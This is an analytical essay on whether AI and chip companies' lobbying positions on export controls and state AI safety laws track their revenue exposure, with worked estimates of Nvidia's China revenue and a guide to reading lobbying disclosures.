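# Do AI companies' regulatory positions follow their revenue exposure?

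## The question, the companies and the rules at stake

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence take much of their advice from the companies they regulate. Two of those companies have given Washington opposite advice on one of the most contested questions, whether American firms may sell advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which designs most of the processors that train and run AI models, spent 2025 and most of 2026 asking for permission to sell there. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the government to block more of those sales. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House called for controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the existing limits. Each request fits the company's business, because Chinese technology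 firms buy Nvidia's chips and build models that compete with Anthropic's.

That fit suggests the general claim that a company's position on a rule follows the revenue the rule puts at stake. "Position" here means what a company asks government to do about a named rule or bill. The company may support it, oppose it, support it with changes, or ask for nothing. "Revenue exposure" is the share of a company's revenue that the rule would remove, restore or make more expensive to earn.

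The claim matters beyond chips because much of AI safety still rests on self-governance, or safety rules that companies write, apply and can change themselves, without outside enforcement. If companies' advice tracks their income closely, governments have reason to discount it and to wonder how the companies treat their own safety rules when those become expensive. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, raised that doubt at a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December 2026, when he asked whether such companies can hold America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

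### Who sells what to whom

Toolmakers are at the start of the supply chain. ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States sell the machines that print and etch circuits on silicon to chip factories, many of them Chinese. ASML has told investors that China will bring in about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

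Nvidia and its smaller competitor AMD design AI chips, which TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes. The finished chips go to computer makers, cloud companies, AI developers and, when Washington and Beijing both allow it, Chinese firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. How much Nvidia has at stake depends heavily on which sales are counted. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Sales like these, which the company actually made and reported in its accounts, are its realised exposure. Companies more often cite blocked revenue, the sales they say they would make if government lifted a rule. These figures are estimates, usually the companies' own.

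Nvidia also has indirect demand from Chinese customers, who rent its chips over the internet from data centres in Singapore or Malaysia. When the US government restricted that trade in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia would lose between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports both this forecast and the response of Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, who expected no harm to overall revenue because customers were already queuing for newer chips.

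Cloud companies buy chips in bulk and rent out computing time. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and there are also smaller specialists called neoclouds, many of them outside the United States. Chip rules affect these companies through their foreign data centres. Google told the White House in 2025 that a rule on chip exports to third countries placed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, so a measure that reduces Nvidia's sales would not necessarily reduce theirs.

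AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train models. Most sell access to them by subscription or by usage, though Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. Laws target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and define them by computing power, revenue or both. Chips are a cost for these companies. Export controls on chips restrict the supplies of their Chinese competitors without affecting their own sales, while safety laws apply directly to the frontier developers. Google and Microsoft both rent out computing and sell models, so one rule can help one part of either company and hurt another.

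### The rules on chips and the rules on safety

Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell certain chips, chipmaking tools or related services abroad, above all to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the main controls on AI chips and toolmaking equipment in October 2022. It tightened them in October 2023 to cover chips that Nvidia had modified to fall below the original limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the "AI diffusion" rule, which Google complained about and which sorted countries into tiers with different import allowances. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. It had also halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, but it reversed that decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Trump then agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy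 the stronger H200, and BIS began considering those applications case by case in January 2026. Beijing then restricted the imports to push Chinese firms towards domestic chips, and Nvidia stopped the shipments in November 2026.

Congress had meanwhile moved in the other direction. In July 2026, Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that three export bills were set to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

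- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools, including those of ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

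Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, approved it on 3 December. BIS had already issued a rule on remote access, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule extends licensing to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore keep buying chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

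The safety rules began in the states. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and let the state's attorney general sue over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a law focused on disclosure. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers in California to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois followed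 in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to another Morrison Foerster note, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, could undo all of these. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, and the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

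A chip ban threatens far more revenue than a disclosure law, because it eliminates sales, while the latter only makes revenue slightly more expensive to earn. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which the act starts to apply to a company. Compliance staff and audits cost more than that, and a delayed product launch could cost far more. Still, on exposure alone, one would expect companies to fight much harder over chip bans than over safety reports.

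### How companies press their case

Companies reach government through several channels, and each leaves a different record. Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies file quarterly reports, which give their total spending and the issues they lobbied on, but not the side they took. Lobbying spending on AI reached a record $130 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both hit new highs in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Public comments, which are written submissions to an agency on a proposed rule or a request for information, do state a side, but the record is incomplete. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google made their proposals for the White House's AI plan known in March 2025, but Meta did not.

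Trade associations lobby for many companies at once, so a member can benefit from a position without signing it. The Semiconductor Industry Association lobbies for chip companies in this way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the House and Senate armed services committees, which handle the bill that now carries the chip measures. Election spending is a newer way to influence policy. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

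The most valuable channel may be the least documented. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Huang lobbied for months before the January 2026 decision on the H200, and that he told senators Trump had phoned him twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive that November.

### The claim and its three rivals

Senator Elizabeth Warren made the popular version of the claim at the same hearing, accusing Huang of having spent years "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security. The claim makes two testable predictions. First, companies with the most revenue at risk from a rule should oppose it most firmly, those that stand to regain revenue should support it, and those with little at stake should mostly keep quiet. Second, after a company's exposure rises or falls, its position should change accordingly. The claim fails if heavily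 exposed companies often support rules that cost them revenue, if unexposed companies campaign as hard as exposed ones, or if positions stay fixed when exposure changes.

Anthropic does not fit easily with the strict claim that companies' regulatory positions follow their revenue exposure. A ban on chip sales to China takes no sales away from Anthropic, so its own exposure is close to zero and the claim predicts that it would stay silent. Instead, it has campaigned for tighter controls, a position that suits its business but that its revenue exposure doesn't explain.

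The nearest alternative is raising rivals' costs, a strategy that the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983. A company using it backs a rule because the rule burdens competitors more than itself. A ban that leaves Chinese developers short of chips would fit this description. So might a safety law, if the developer that supports it already does what the law requires and its competitors do not. Laws that spare developers below $500 million in revenue put their heaviest duties on large companies, so any advantage would have to come at the expense of other large developers. This complicates the usual accusation that large companies favour regulation in order to crush small ones. Where this sort of lobbying succeeds widely enough, the result is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

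A company may also mean what it says. Anthropic and Nvidia both cite national security, Anthropic to support controls and Nvidia to oppose them. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Sincerity is hard to establish from outside, partly because people tend to come to believe what makes them money. The causation can also run the other way, since founders choose businesses that suit their convictions. Support for a rule that costs the company money is therefore much better evidence of belief than support for a rule that costs it nothing.

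The last rival explanation is that companies follow whoever holds power. According to Meyer, OpenAI called loudly for AI legislation during the Biden years. By March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, it was asking for a voluntary framework that would preempt state laws. This explanation is harder to apply to chip policy, because the White House and Congress have disagreed, so a company can side with one and oppose the other.

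| Explanation | Positions across companies | When a company's exposure changes |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue exposure | The most exposed oppose hardest; the unexposed stay silent | The position moves with it, after the change |
| Raising rivals' costs | Companies back rules that cost competitors more than themselves, including rules that cost them nothing | The position moves only if the gap between their costs and competitors' costs moves |
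| Sincere belief | Positions match reasons the company gave earlier, even where they cost it money | The position stays put |
| Following power | Companies with different exposure drift to the same side, that of whoever governs | The position stays put until power changes hands |

All four can predict the same position on a single rule, so changes over time are the most informative evidence, provided that only one thing changes at once. That rarely happens, as the end of 2026 shows. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that both chipmakers were still lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. By 3 December, Senator Jim Banks, whose similar bill Nvidia had lobbied against in 2025, was asking Huang how he could now say he supported it. In between, Nvidia had stopped its licensed sales to China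 and told investors to expect no revenue there, so a ban would cost it less. But Huang had also resigned and returned amid a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for smuggling chips. Lawmakers had told Reuters, for *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), that the affair made new controls more likely to pass. Falling exposure and a hostile Congress both predict a softer line from Nvidia, and the timing cannot separate their effects.

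## Measuring how much revenue a rule puts at risk

Nvidia's figures support estimates from zero to about a quarter for the share of its revenue that depended on China at the end of 2026. Each estimate is arithmetically correct, but they differ in which sales they include, over which period, and whether they add sales that Nvidia never made. Anyone testing whether Nvidia's position followed its exposure should choose a measure before looking at the position, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the figure that fits.

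The share of revenue a rule puts at risk is the revenue at stake divided by the company's total revenue for the same period. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the revenue at stake.

### What counts as Chinese revenue

Companies that sell shares to the American public file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The table of revenue by region is usually in the notes to the accounts, alongside the breakdown by business segment. Nvidia's is in Note 16. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2026 covers nearly all of calendar 2025.

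Nvidia attributed 20 per cent of its fiscal 2024 revenue to China including Hong Kong ($12.3 billion of $60.9 billion). The share was 19 per cent in fiscal 2025 ($25.0 billion of $130.5 billion) and 9 per cent in fiscal 2026 ($19.7 billion of $215.9 billion).

Those shares depend on a choice that Nvidia made in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Until then it had assigned each sale to the country to which it sent the bill. Since then it has used the country where the customer has its headquarters, and it has recalculated earlier years to match. Nvidia's explanation is that headquarters give a better picture of where its revenue comes from. Fiscal 2025 is a year for which both versions exist:

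| Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3bn (47%) | $77.5bn (59%) |
| Singapore | $23.7bn (18%) | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | $20.6bn (16%) | $23.6bn (18%) |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1bn (13%) | $25.0bn (19%) |
| Other | $7.9bn (6%) | $4.4bn (3%) |

The change in method added $7.9 billion to Nvidia's reported China revenue without any additional sales. Most of the difference comes from Singapore, where many customers centralise their invoices. Nvidia billed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent of its products there. The new method moved $27.2 billion out of the Singapore and "Other" lines, with about 60 per cent going to the United States, 29 per cent to China and the rest to Taiwan.

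The two methods also give different trends, which matters more for a test that relies on changes over time. By billing location, China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in fiscal 2023 to 17 per cent in fiscal 2024 and 13 per cent in fiscal 2025. An analyst using these figures in early 2025 would have concluded that the export controls of 2022 and 2023 had cut Nvidia's dependence on China by more than a third. By headquarters, however, the share fell only one point between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, so the analyst would have looked for a softening in Nvidia's position without good reason.

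Neither method is right for every rule. The licence requirement that stopped Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 applied to exports into China, so the destination of the goods mattered. The November 2026 rule on remote access depends largely on where the company using the computing power and the company buying the chips have their headquarters. Headquarters figures come closer to measuring what that rule affects, but they miss some Chinese use of chips abroad. If a Chinese firm buys chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia counts the sale as Chinese, but if the firm rents the same chips from a Malaysian cloud company, Nvidia counts its sale to the cloud company under "Other".

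Taiwan is the other place where Nvidia's direct customer may not be the end customer. Contract manufacturers there buy Nvidia's chips, build them into servers and sell the servers on. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24 per cent could have come from anywhere else. Even if all $42.3 billion of Taiwanese revenue came from data-centre products, that remainder would be about $10.2 billion. Adding all of it to China would raise China's share of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue from 9 to 14 per cent. The 14 per cent is an upper limit, and the true increase is probably much smaller because customers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan itself also buy servers.

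### Counting only the products the rule covers

Nvidia's geographic revenue table covers everything it sells, including gaming cards, workstation graphics, networking equipment and computers for cars, but an export rule on AI chips covers only some of those products. Nvidia reports revenue by place and by product but publishes no table that combines them, so the revenue from a given product in a given place has to come from other statements.

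Nvidia's reported sales give an unusually good measure of the revenue exposed to a ban on the H20. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, out of total revenue of $44.1 billion. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so a ban on that chip alone would put about 10 per cent of the quarter's revenue at risk. The government announced the licence requirement on 9 April, less than three weeks before the quarter ended.

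Nvidia's H20 sales to China came to about $4.7 billion in fiscal 2026, so about $15 billion of its Chinese revenue came from other products. Gaming cards and automotive products cannot plausibly explain all of that, because Chinese customers would then have accounted for two-thirds of Nvidia's $22.2 billion worldwide revenue outside data centres. Some of the $15 billion must have come from data-centre products other than the H20, perhaps networking equipment or systems that Chinese companies bought for use abroad. Whether a new rule threatens that revenue depends on the rule's wording and cannot be worked out from China's 9 per cent headline share.

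### Why realised exposure shrinks once a rule takes effect

Realised exposure counts only sales that a company actually made. It is useful because auditors check the annual figures, but the rule under study changes the sales being counted. In August 2025 the government granted licences for some H20 shipments, and Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its fiscal 2026 annual report, puts the resulting revenue at about $60 million. That was about 0.03% of Nvidia's revenue over the nine months after April 2025. Measured this way, Nvidia had almost no stake in the rule, even though it had just lost a tenth of its sales to it.

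A falling share does not prove that the rule caused the decline, though. Between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, Nvidia's revenue from China fell by $5.4 billion, while its revenue from everywhere else grew by 86 per cent. China's share of the total fell by about ten points, from 19 to about 9 per cent. If Chinese sales had held steady at $25.0 billion, the share would still have dropped to about 11 per cent, so roughly eight of the ten points came from growth in other countries and only two from lower sales in China.

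Taken literally, Nvidia's forecasts for fiscal 2027 imply that a complete ban on selling data-centre computing chips to China would cost it none of the revenue it expects, so its realised exposure is zero. In February 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $78.0 billion for the first quarter and assumed that none would come from those sales. It made the same assumption for each of the next three quarters, including in its latest forecast of $130 billion for the quarter that ends in January 2027 (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

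These forecasts are deliberately cautious, however. In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) forecast third-quarter revenue of $108 billion, again assuming no computing revenue from China. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China that quarter and reported total revenue of $115.8 billion. The Chinese sales made up about three-tenths of the amount by which Nvidia beat its forecast, and 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue. A company that leaves China out of its forecast is telling investors not to count on that revenue, but its management may still want it.

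Revenue also leaves out what a company loses on goods it has already made or ordered. The April 2025 requirement left Nvidia with H20 stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use, and it recorded a $4.5 billion charge. That reduced its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) by about ten percentage points for the quarter. The exposure fraction should exclude the charge because it measures only sales, but any account of what was at stake should include both. The charge gave Nvidia a reason to fight for permission to sell the H20 even if demand for newer chips was strong everywhere else.

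### Putting a figure on blocked revenue

Blocked revenue is meant to fill the gap by adding the sales a company would make without the rule. Nvidia's argument rests mostly on an estimate that the Chinese market for more competitive data-centre chips is worth about $50 billion a year. VectorShift, which publishes summaries of earnings calls, attributes the estimate to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the company's November 2025 call with investors. Huang was asking Washington for access to that market when he gave it.

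The arithmetic needs some care, because new sales raise the company's total revenue as well as its Chinese revenue. Suppose $50 billion had replaced all of Nvidia's actual Chinese sales in fiscal 2026:

- Revenue outside China was $215.9 billion minus $19.7 billion, or $196.3 billion.
- Adding $50 billion gives a total of $246.3 billion.
- China's share is $50 billion divided by $246.3 billion, or about 20 per cent.

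Dividing $50 billion by the actual total of $215.9 billion would give 23 per cent, which overstates the share.

But Huang's estimate concerned data-centre computing chips, and Chinese customers could still buy gaming cards if the ban were lifted. If the $50 billion had replaced only the H20 sales, Nvidia would have kept its other $15 billion in Chinese revenue. Chinese revenue would then have been $65 billion out of $261 billion, or 25 per cent.

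One way to check Huang's estimate is against Nvidia's own growth. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, Nvidia's Chinese revenue roughly doubled, growing slightly more slowly than its revenue elsewhere. If Chinese sales had grown by 86 per cent in fiscal 2026, like the rest of the business, they would have reached about $47 billion. That is close to Huang's figure, although the $47 billion covers all products and his figure covers only one kind.

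The H20 charge suggests a lower figure. It covered stock and orders to which Nvidia had committed money, valued at cost, so the sales they would have supported depend on the profit margin. At a 75 per cent gross margin, Nvidia's company-wide figure for fiscal 2025, $4.5 billion of costs would support $18 billion of sales. At 50 per cent, they would support $9 billion. Either amount is substantial. But stock and orders at one moment do not amount to a full year's supply, so the charge is weak evidence against the higher figure.

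The most telling evidence is how little Nvidia sold in China after Washington relaxed the rule. The H20 licences of August 2025 brought in $60 million. According to VectorShift's summary, large orders never arrived because of geopolitical problems and stronger competition within China. Sales of the more powerful H200 also began slowly. In February 2026 Nvidia had a licence to sell small amounts but had earned no revenue from it and had no assurance that China would let the chips in. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that, according to a senior US Commerce Department official, deliveries had started by mid-July in very limited quantities. The following quarter's $2.4 billion would be $9.6 billion over a year, about a fifth of Huang's estimate.

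Washington caused part of the shortfall by limiting who could buy the chips and requiring them to pass through the United States, where they incurred a 25 per cent tariff. Beijing caused another part. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Lifting the American rule would not have released the chips in Hong Kong, so Nvidia's exposure to that rule should exclude sales that Beijing blocks, even though the $50 billion figure covers sales blocked by either government.

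The revenue a rule puts at risk also depends on supply. In late 2025, according to VectorShift, cloud companies had sold out their computing capacity, and shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity were among the limits on supply. When chips are that scarce, Nvidia can sell a chip to a buyer in Texas if it cannot sell it in Shanghai, so the ban costs little revenue. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, made essentially this argument about the remote-access rule. The argument holds best over a few quarters. By late 2026 Nvidia had raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, and a company that can expand output that fast could eventually serve China as well as its existing customers.

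The $50 billion also becomes a smaller share of revenue as Nvidia grows. If Nvidia meets its forecast for the final quarter, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion. With $50 billion added to that total, China's share would be about 11 per cent, roughly half the figure for a year earlier, unless the Chinese market has grown as well.

| Measure of Nvidia's exposure to China | Chinese sales | Share of revenue |
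|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, by billing location | $17.1bn | 13% |
| Fiscal 2025, by customer headquarters | $25.0bn | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026, by customer headquarters | $19.7bn | 9% |
| H20 chips only, quarter to April 2025 | $4.6bn | 10% |
| Licensed Hopper chips only, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4bn | 2% |
| Computing chips in Nvidia's forecast, quarter to January 2027 | None | 0% |
| Fiscal 2026, if $50bn replaced all Chinese sales | $50bn | 20% |
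| Fiscal 2026, if $50bn replaced only H20 sales | $65bn | 25% |
| Fiscal 2027 forecast plus $50bn of computing chips | $50bn | 11% |

For a rule that would ban a chip already on sale, the best measure of revenue at risk is the chip's realised revenue in the last quarter before the rule. For a proposal to lift an existing ban, realised revenue is nearly useless, and the analyst has to estimate blocked revenue, preferably as a range. Nvidia's range for late 2026 runs from 2 per cent, which it earned under licence, to about 11 per cent, if Huang was right and Beijing opened the market. The lower end deserves more weight because it reflects actual purchases.

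### Chipmakers and toolmakers with other products

The same steps work for Nvidia's competitors and suppliers, but the product correction changes. AMD sells AI chips alongside processors for ordinary computers, so its total Chinese revenue would overstate its stake in a ban on AI chips. The correct numerator is its Chinese revenue from chips above the rule's performance limit, plus any sales that earlier limits have blocked.

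Exposure has to be measured differently for toolmakers, because an etching machine stays in the factory that buys it and the MATCH Act would restrict servicing tools as well as selling them. The factory's location therefore matters more than its owner's headquarters, and income from maintaining machines already in China counts along with new sales. ASML forecasts that China will supply about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue. That is the most any one bill could put at risk, since a bill may cover only some of its machines or customers, but it is still a far larger share than Nvidia was earning from licensed chips. On realised exposure alone, ASML had more reason than Nvidia to worry about Congress in late 2026.

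### Exposure to a safety law

Safety laws impose duties on companies that keep selling, so a geographic revenue table doesn't help measure the effect of these laws. The relevant measure is the cost of those duties as a share of income, which depends on four things.

The first step is to check whether the law covers the company. A company below a law's threshold, such as the $500 million in annual revenue that New York's RAISE Act sets, has no direct exposure, however dangerous its models might be. Once it crosses the threshold, its exposure jumps from zero to the full cost of compliance. Growing companies therefore have a reason to take an interest in a law before it applies to them.

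Among the companies a law covers, revenue exposure depends most on the share of income that comes from AI models. The same duty would cost specialists such as OpenAI and Anthropic a much larger share of their revenue than it would cost Google, Microsoft or Meta, which have other large businesses.

The revenue a rule puts at risk also depends on how a company releases its models. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, correct faults and withdraw the model, but one that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. A law that requires developers to monitor or shut down their models after release would therefore be far harder on open developers than one that requires a published safety plan. Open developers can also earn income from their models indirectly. Nvidia gives away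 its Nemotron models, and it warns in its annual report that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers run it on competitors' hardware. If a rule against open release reduced Nvidia's revenue, the loss would be in chip sales.

The last element is the cost of compliance, which has a fixed part (staff, testing and audits) and a part that grows with revenue, mainly the income a company loses if the law delays a launch. Three invented companies show how these interact. Compliance costs each company $20 million a year, and the law delays one of its new models by 30 days. That model would have added 20 per cent to the company's income from models.

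| Invented company | Total revenue | Revenue from models | Cost of staff and audits | Cost of delay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | $600m | $600m | $20m | $10m | 5% |
| Large specialist developer | $10bn | $10bn | $20m | $164m | 1.8% |
| Diversified technology company | $400bn | $10bn | $20m | $164m | 0.05% |

The large specialist and the diversified company lose the same amount of money, but relative to revenue the specialist's loss is about forty times larger. The small developer's main burden is the fixed cost, which a higher revenue threshold would remove. If revenue exposure drove positions on safety law, specialist developers would fight hardest, developers just above the threshold would ask for a higher one, and diversified companies would put little effort into opposition.

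These results depend heavily on the assumed delay. With no delay, the large specialist's exposure falls to 0.2 per cent, and exposure under a disclosure law that doesn't affect launch dates may be close to that. With a 90-day delay, it rises to about 5 per cent. A mandatory pause would be much closer to an export ban. If every competitor had to wait as well, customers couldn't switch to another supplier, and much of the revenue would be delayed rather than lost.

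### Where the figures mislead

Some chips reach China without appearing in any company's Chinese revenue. When a smuggler buys them through a firm in Singapore or Malaysia, the chipmaker records a sale to that firm's country, so resale always makes exposure to China look smaller than it is. The most prominent suspected case is Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer at the centre of the Huang scandal. Caixin reported in headlines in November 2026 that American officials had first investigated it in 2024 and would continue to do so. Such sales also make exposure harder to define, because a stricter rule on tracking chips would threaten revenue that the seller may not know, or may prefer not to know, comes from China.

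Legal rentals have a similar effect on a larger scale. At the rate of the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business brings in about $430 billion a year. Jefferies forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion from the remote-access rule, which is 10 to 14 per cent of that annual revenue. Nvidia's direct licensed sales to China were 2 per cent of revenue. If Jefferies is anywhere near right, most of Nvidia's exposure to China comes from sales that it books to other countries. Kress expects no harm after Nvidia finds other buyers, so both forecasts can be reasonable.

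Product categories can also change between reports. In fiscal 2026 Nvidia listed gaming, professional graphics and cars separately. By August 2026 it was combining its business outside data centres into a single line called "Edge Computing", worth $7.2 billion that quarter. Analysts can't work out Nvidia's gaming revenue from the new figures, which makes it harder to subtract from Chinese revenue. The problem is worse for Google and Microsoft, which may use the same AI model to sell subscriptions, cloud computing and advertising, because no formula divides the income between them cleanly.

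Revenue exposure can also leave out a company's other financial interests. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies, including AI developers that buy its chips, and in infrastructure funds. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it recorded $23.7 billion in gains on shares it owned, about 17 per cent of its profit before tax. If a safety law lowered the value of AI developers, Nvidia could lose money as a shareholder even if its revenue stayed the same.

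Unlisted companies are the hardest to measure. A private developer does not have to publish audited accounts until it registers shares for sale to the public, so outsiders depend on press reports and figures the company chooses to release. Those figures are often a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which for a fast-growing company can be far above what it earned over the past year. A developer with $300 million in revenue over the past year and $50 million in the latest month could truthfully advertise $600 million a year while remaining below a $500 million legal threshold based on past revenue. Comparing the advertised figure with Nvidia's audited revenue would overstate the private company's relative size and understate the burden of any fixed compliance cost.

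## Reading lobbying disclosures

Revenue accounts help show what a company could lose from a rule, and lobbying reports help show how hard it works in Washington to avoid that loss. The reports don't include which side a company took, so Nvidia and Anthropic could both report lobbying on export controls in the first half of 2026 while giving the government opposite advice. The reports are useful for measuring effort and dating when a company started working on a bill, but classifying its position requires other evidence.

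### What companies have to report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers attempts to influence members of Congress, their staff and senior officials in the executive branch. It defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts these people more than once for a client and spends at least 20 per cent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A company with a lobbyist on its staff must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. The large AI and chip companies all spend far more than these thresholds.

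Registered companies and firms file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of 2025 is typical. Each filer gives one good-faith estimate of its total lobbying income or expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and picks general issue codes from a fixed list. Nvidia picked five: trade, energy, labour, the computer industry and defence. Under each code, the filer describes the specific issues, lists the chambers of Congress and agencies it contacted, and names its lobbyists, along with any senior government jobs they used to hold. Under trade, Nvidia listed export controls and the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, a BIS rule that it identified only by the number 00636. It lobbied both chambers, the Commerce and Treasury departments and three White House policy offices.

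Filers also choose among three accounting methods, one based on the act's definitions and two on definitions from tax law, and the choice can change the total. Nvidia (2026) used the business tax definition in its report for the first quarter of 2026. That definition covers state lobbying, appeals to the general public and the part of trade association dues that pays for lobbying. In the executive branch, however, it covers little beyond lobbying of the White House, cabinet secretaries and their deputies. An under secretary runs BIS, so Nvidia's figure probably excludes much of its day-to-day lobbying over chip licences.

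### What the reports leave out

Lobbying disclosures don't divide spending by issue, which is their largest omission apart from the side taken. The blogger cainhillier soon met this problem when trying to map AI lobbying from the filings in *Feeling the Elephant*. In one report from late 2024, an outside firm paid $60,000 by Microsoft described its work as covering AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Outsiders can't tell whether AI accounted for most of the $60,000 or was only mentioned briefly in one meeting.

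A short description can also cover two different interests. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and named export controls among its issues. In June, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, which took its models offline for a time. The phrase could therefore refer to the controls Anthropic wants on Nvidia's chips or to the controls on its own models, which cost it sales.

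Testimony to Congress, comments in a public docket, speeches, newspaper articles and discussions within an official advisory committee do not count as lobbying contacts under the act. The committee exemption matters for Nvidia because Huang sits on the president's council of science advisers. A consultant who plans a campaign but never contacts an official does not have to register. Most public relations work goes unreported under the act's definitions, and election spending is disclosed through a separate system.

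Lobbying disclosures can omit senior executives who lobby, since few of them spend 20 per cent of their time on it, the threshold for being named. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, spoke to senior officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick several times a day, according to CBS News sources whose accounts are summarised in *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026). Nvidia did not list Teter among its lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. This is not evidence of a breach, because he may not have met the threshold, but it means the most influential person in a campaign may be missing from its official record.

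### Getting a usable figure out of the filings

The first step is to download every report the company filed on its own behalf and count each quarter once, because companies sometimes amend their reports. Quiver Quantitative, which republishes filings for investors, listed Nvidia's total for the fourth quarter of 2025 as $1.46 million in one notice and $1.44 million in another. Adding both would roughly double the quarter's total.

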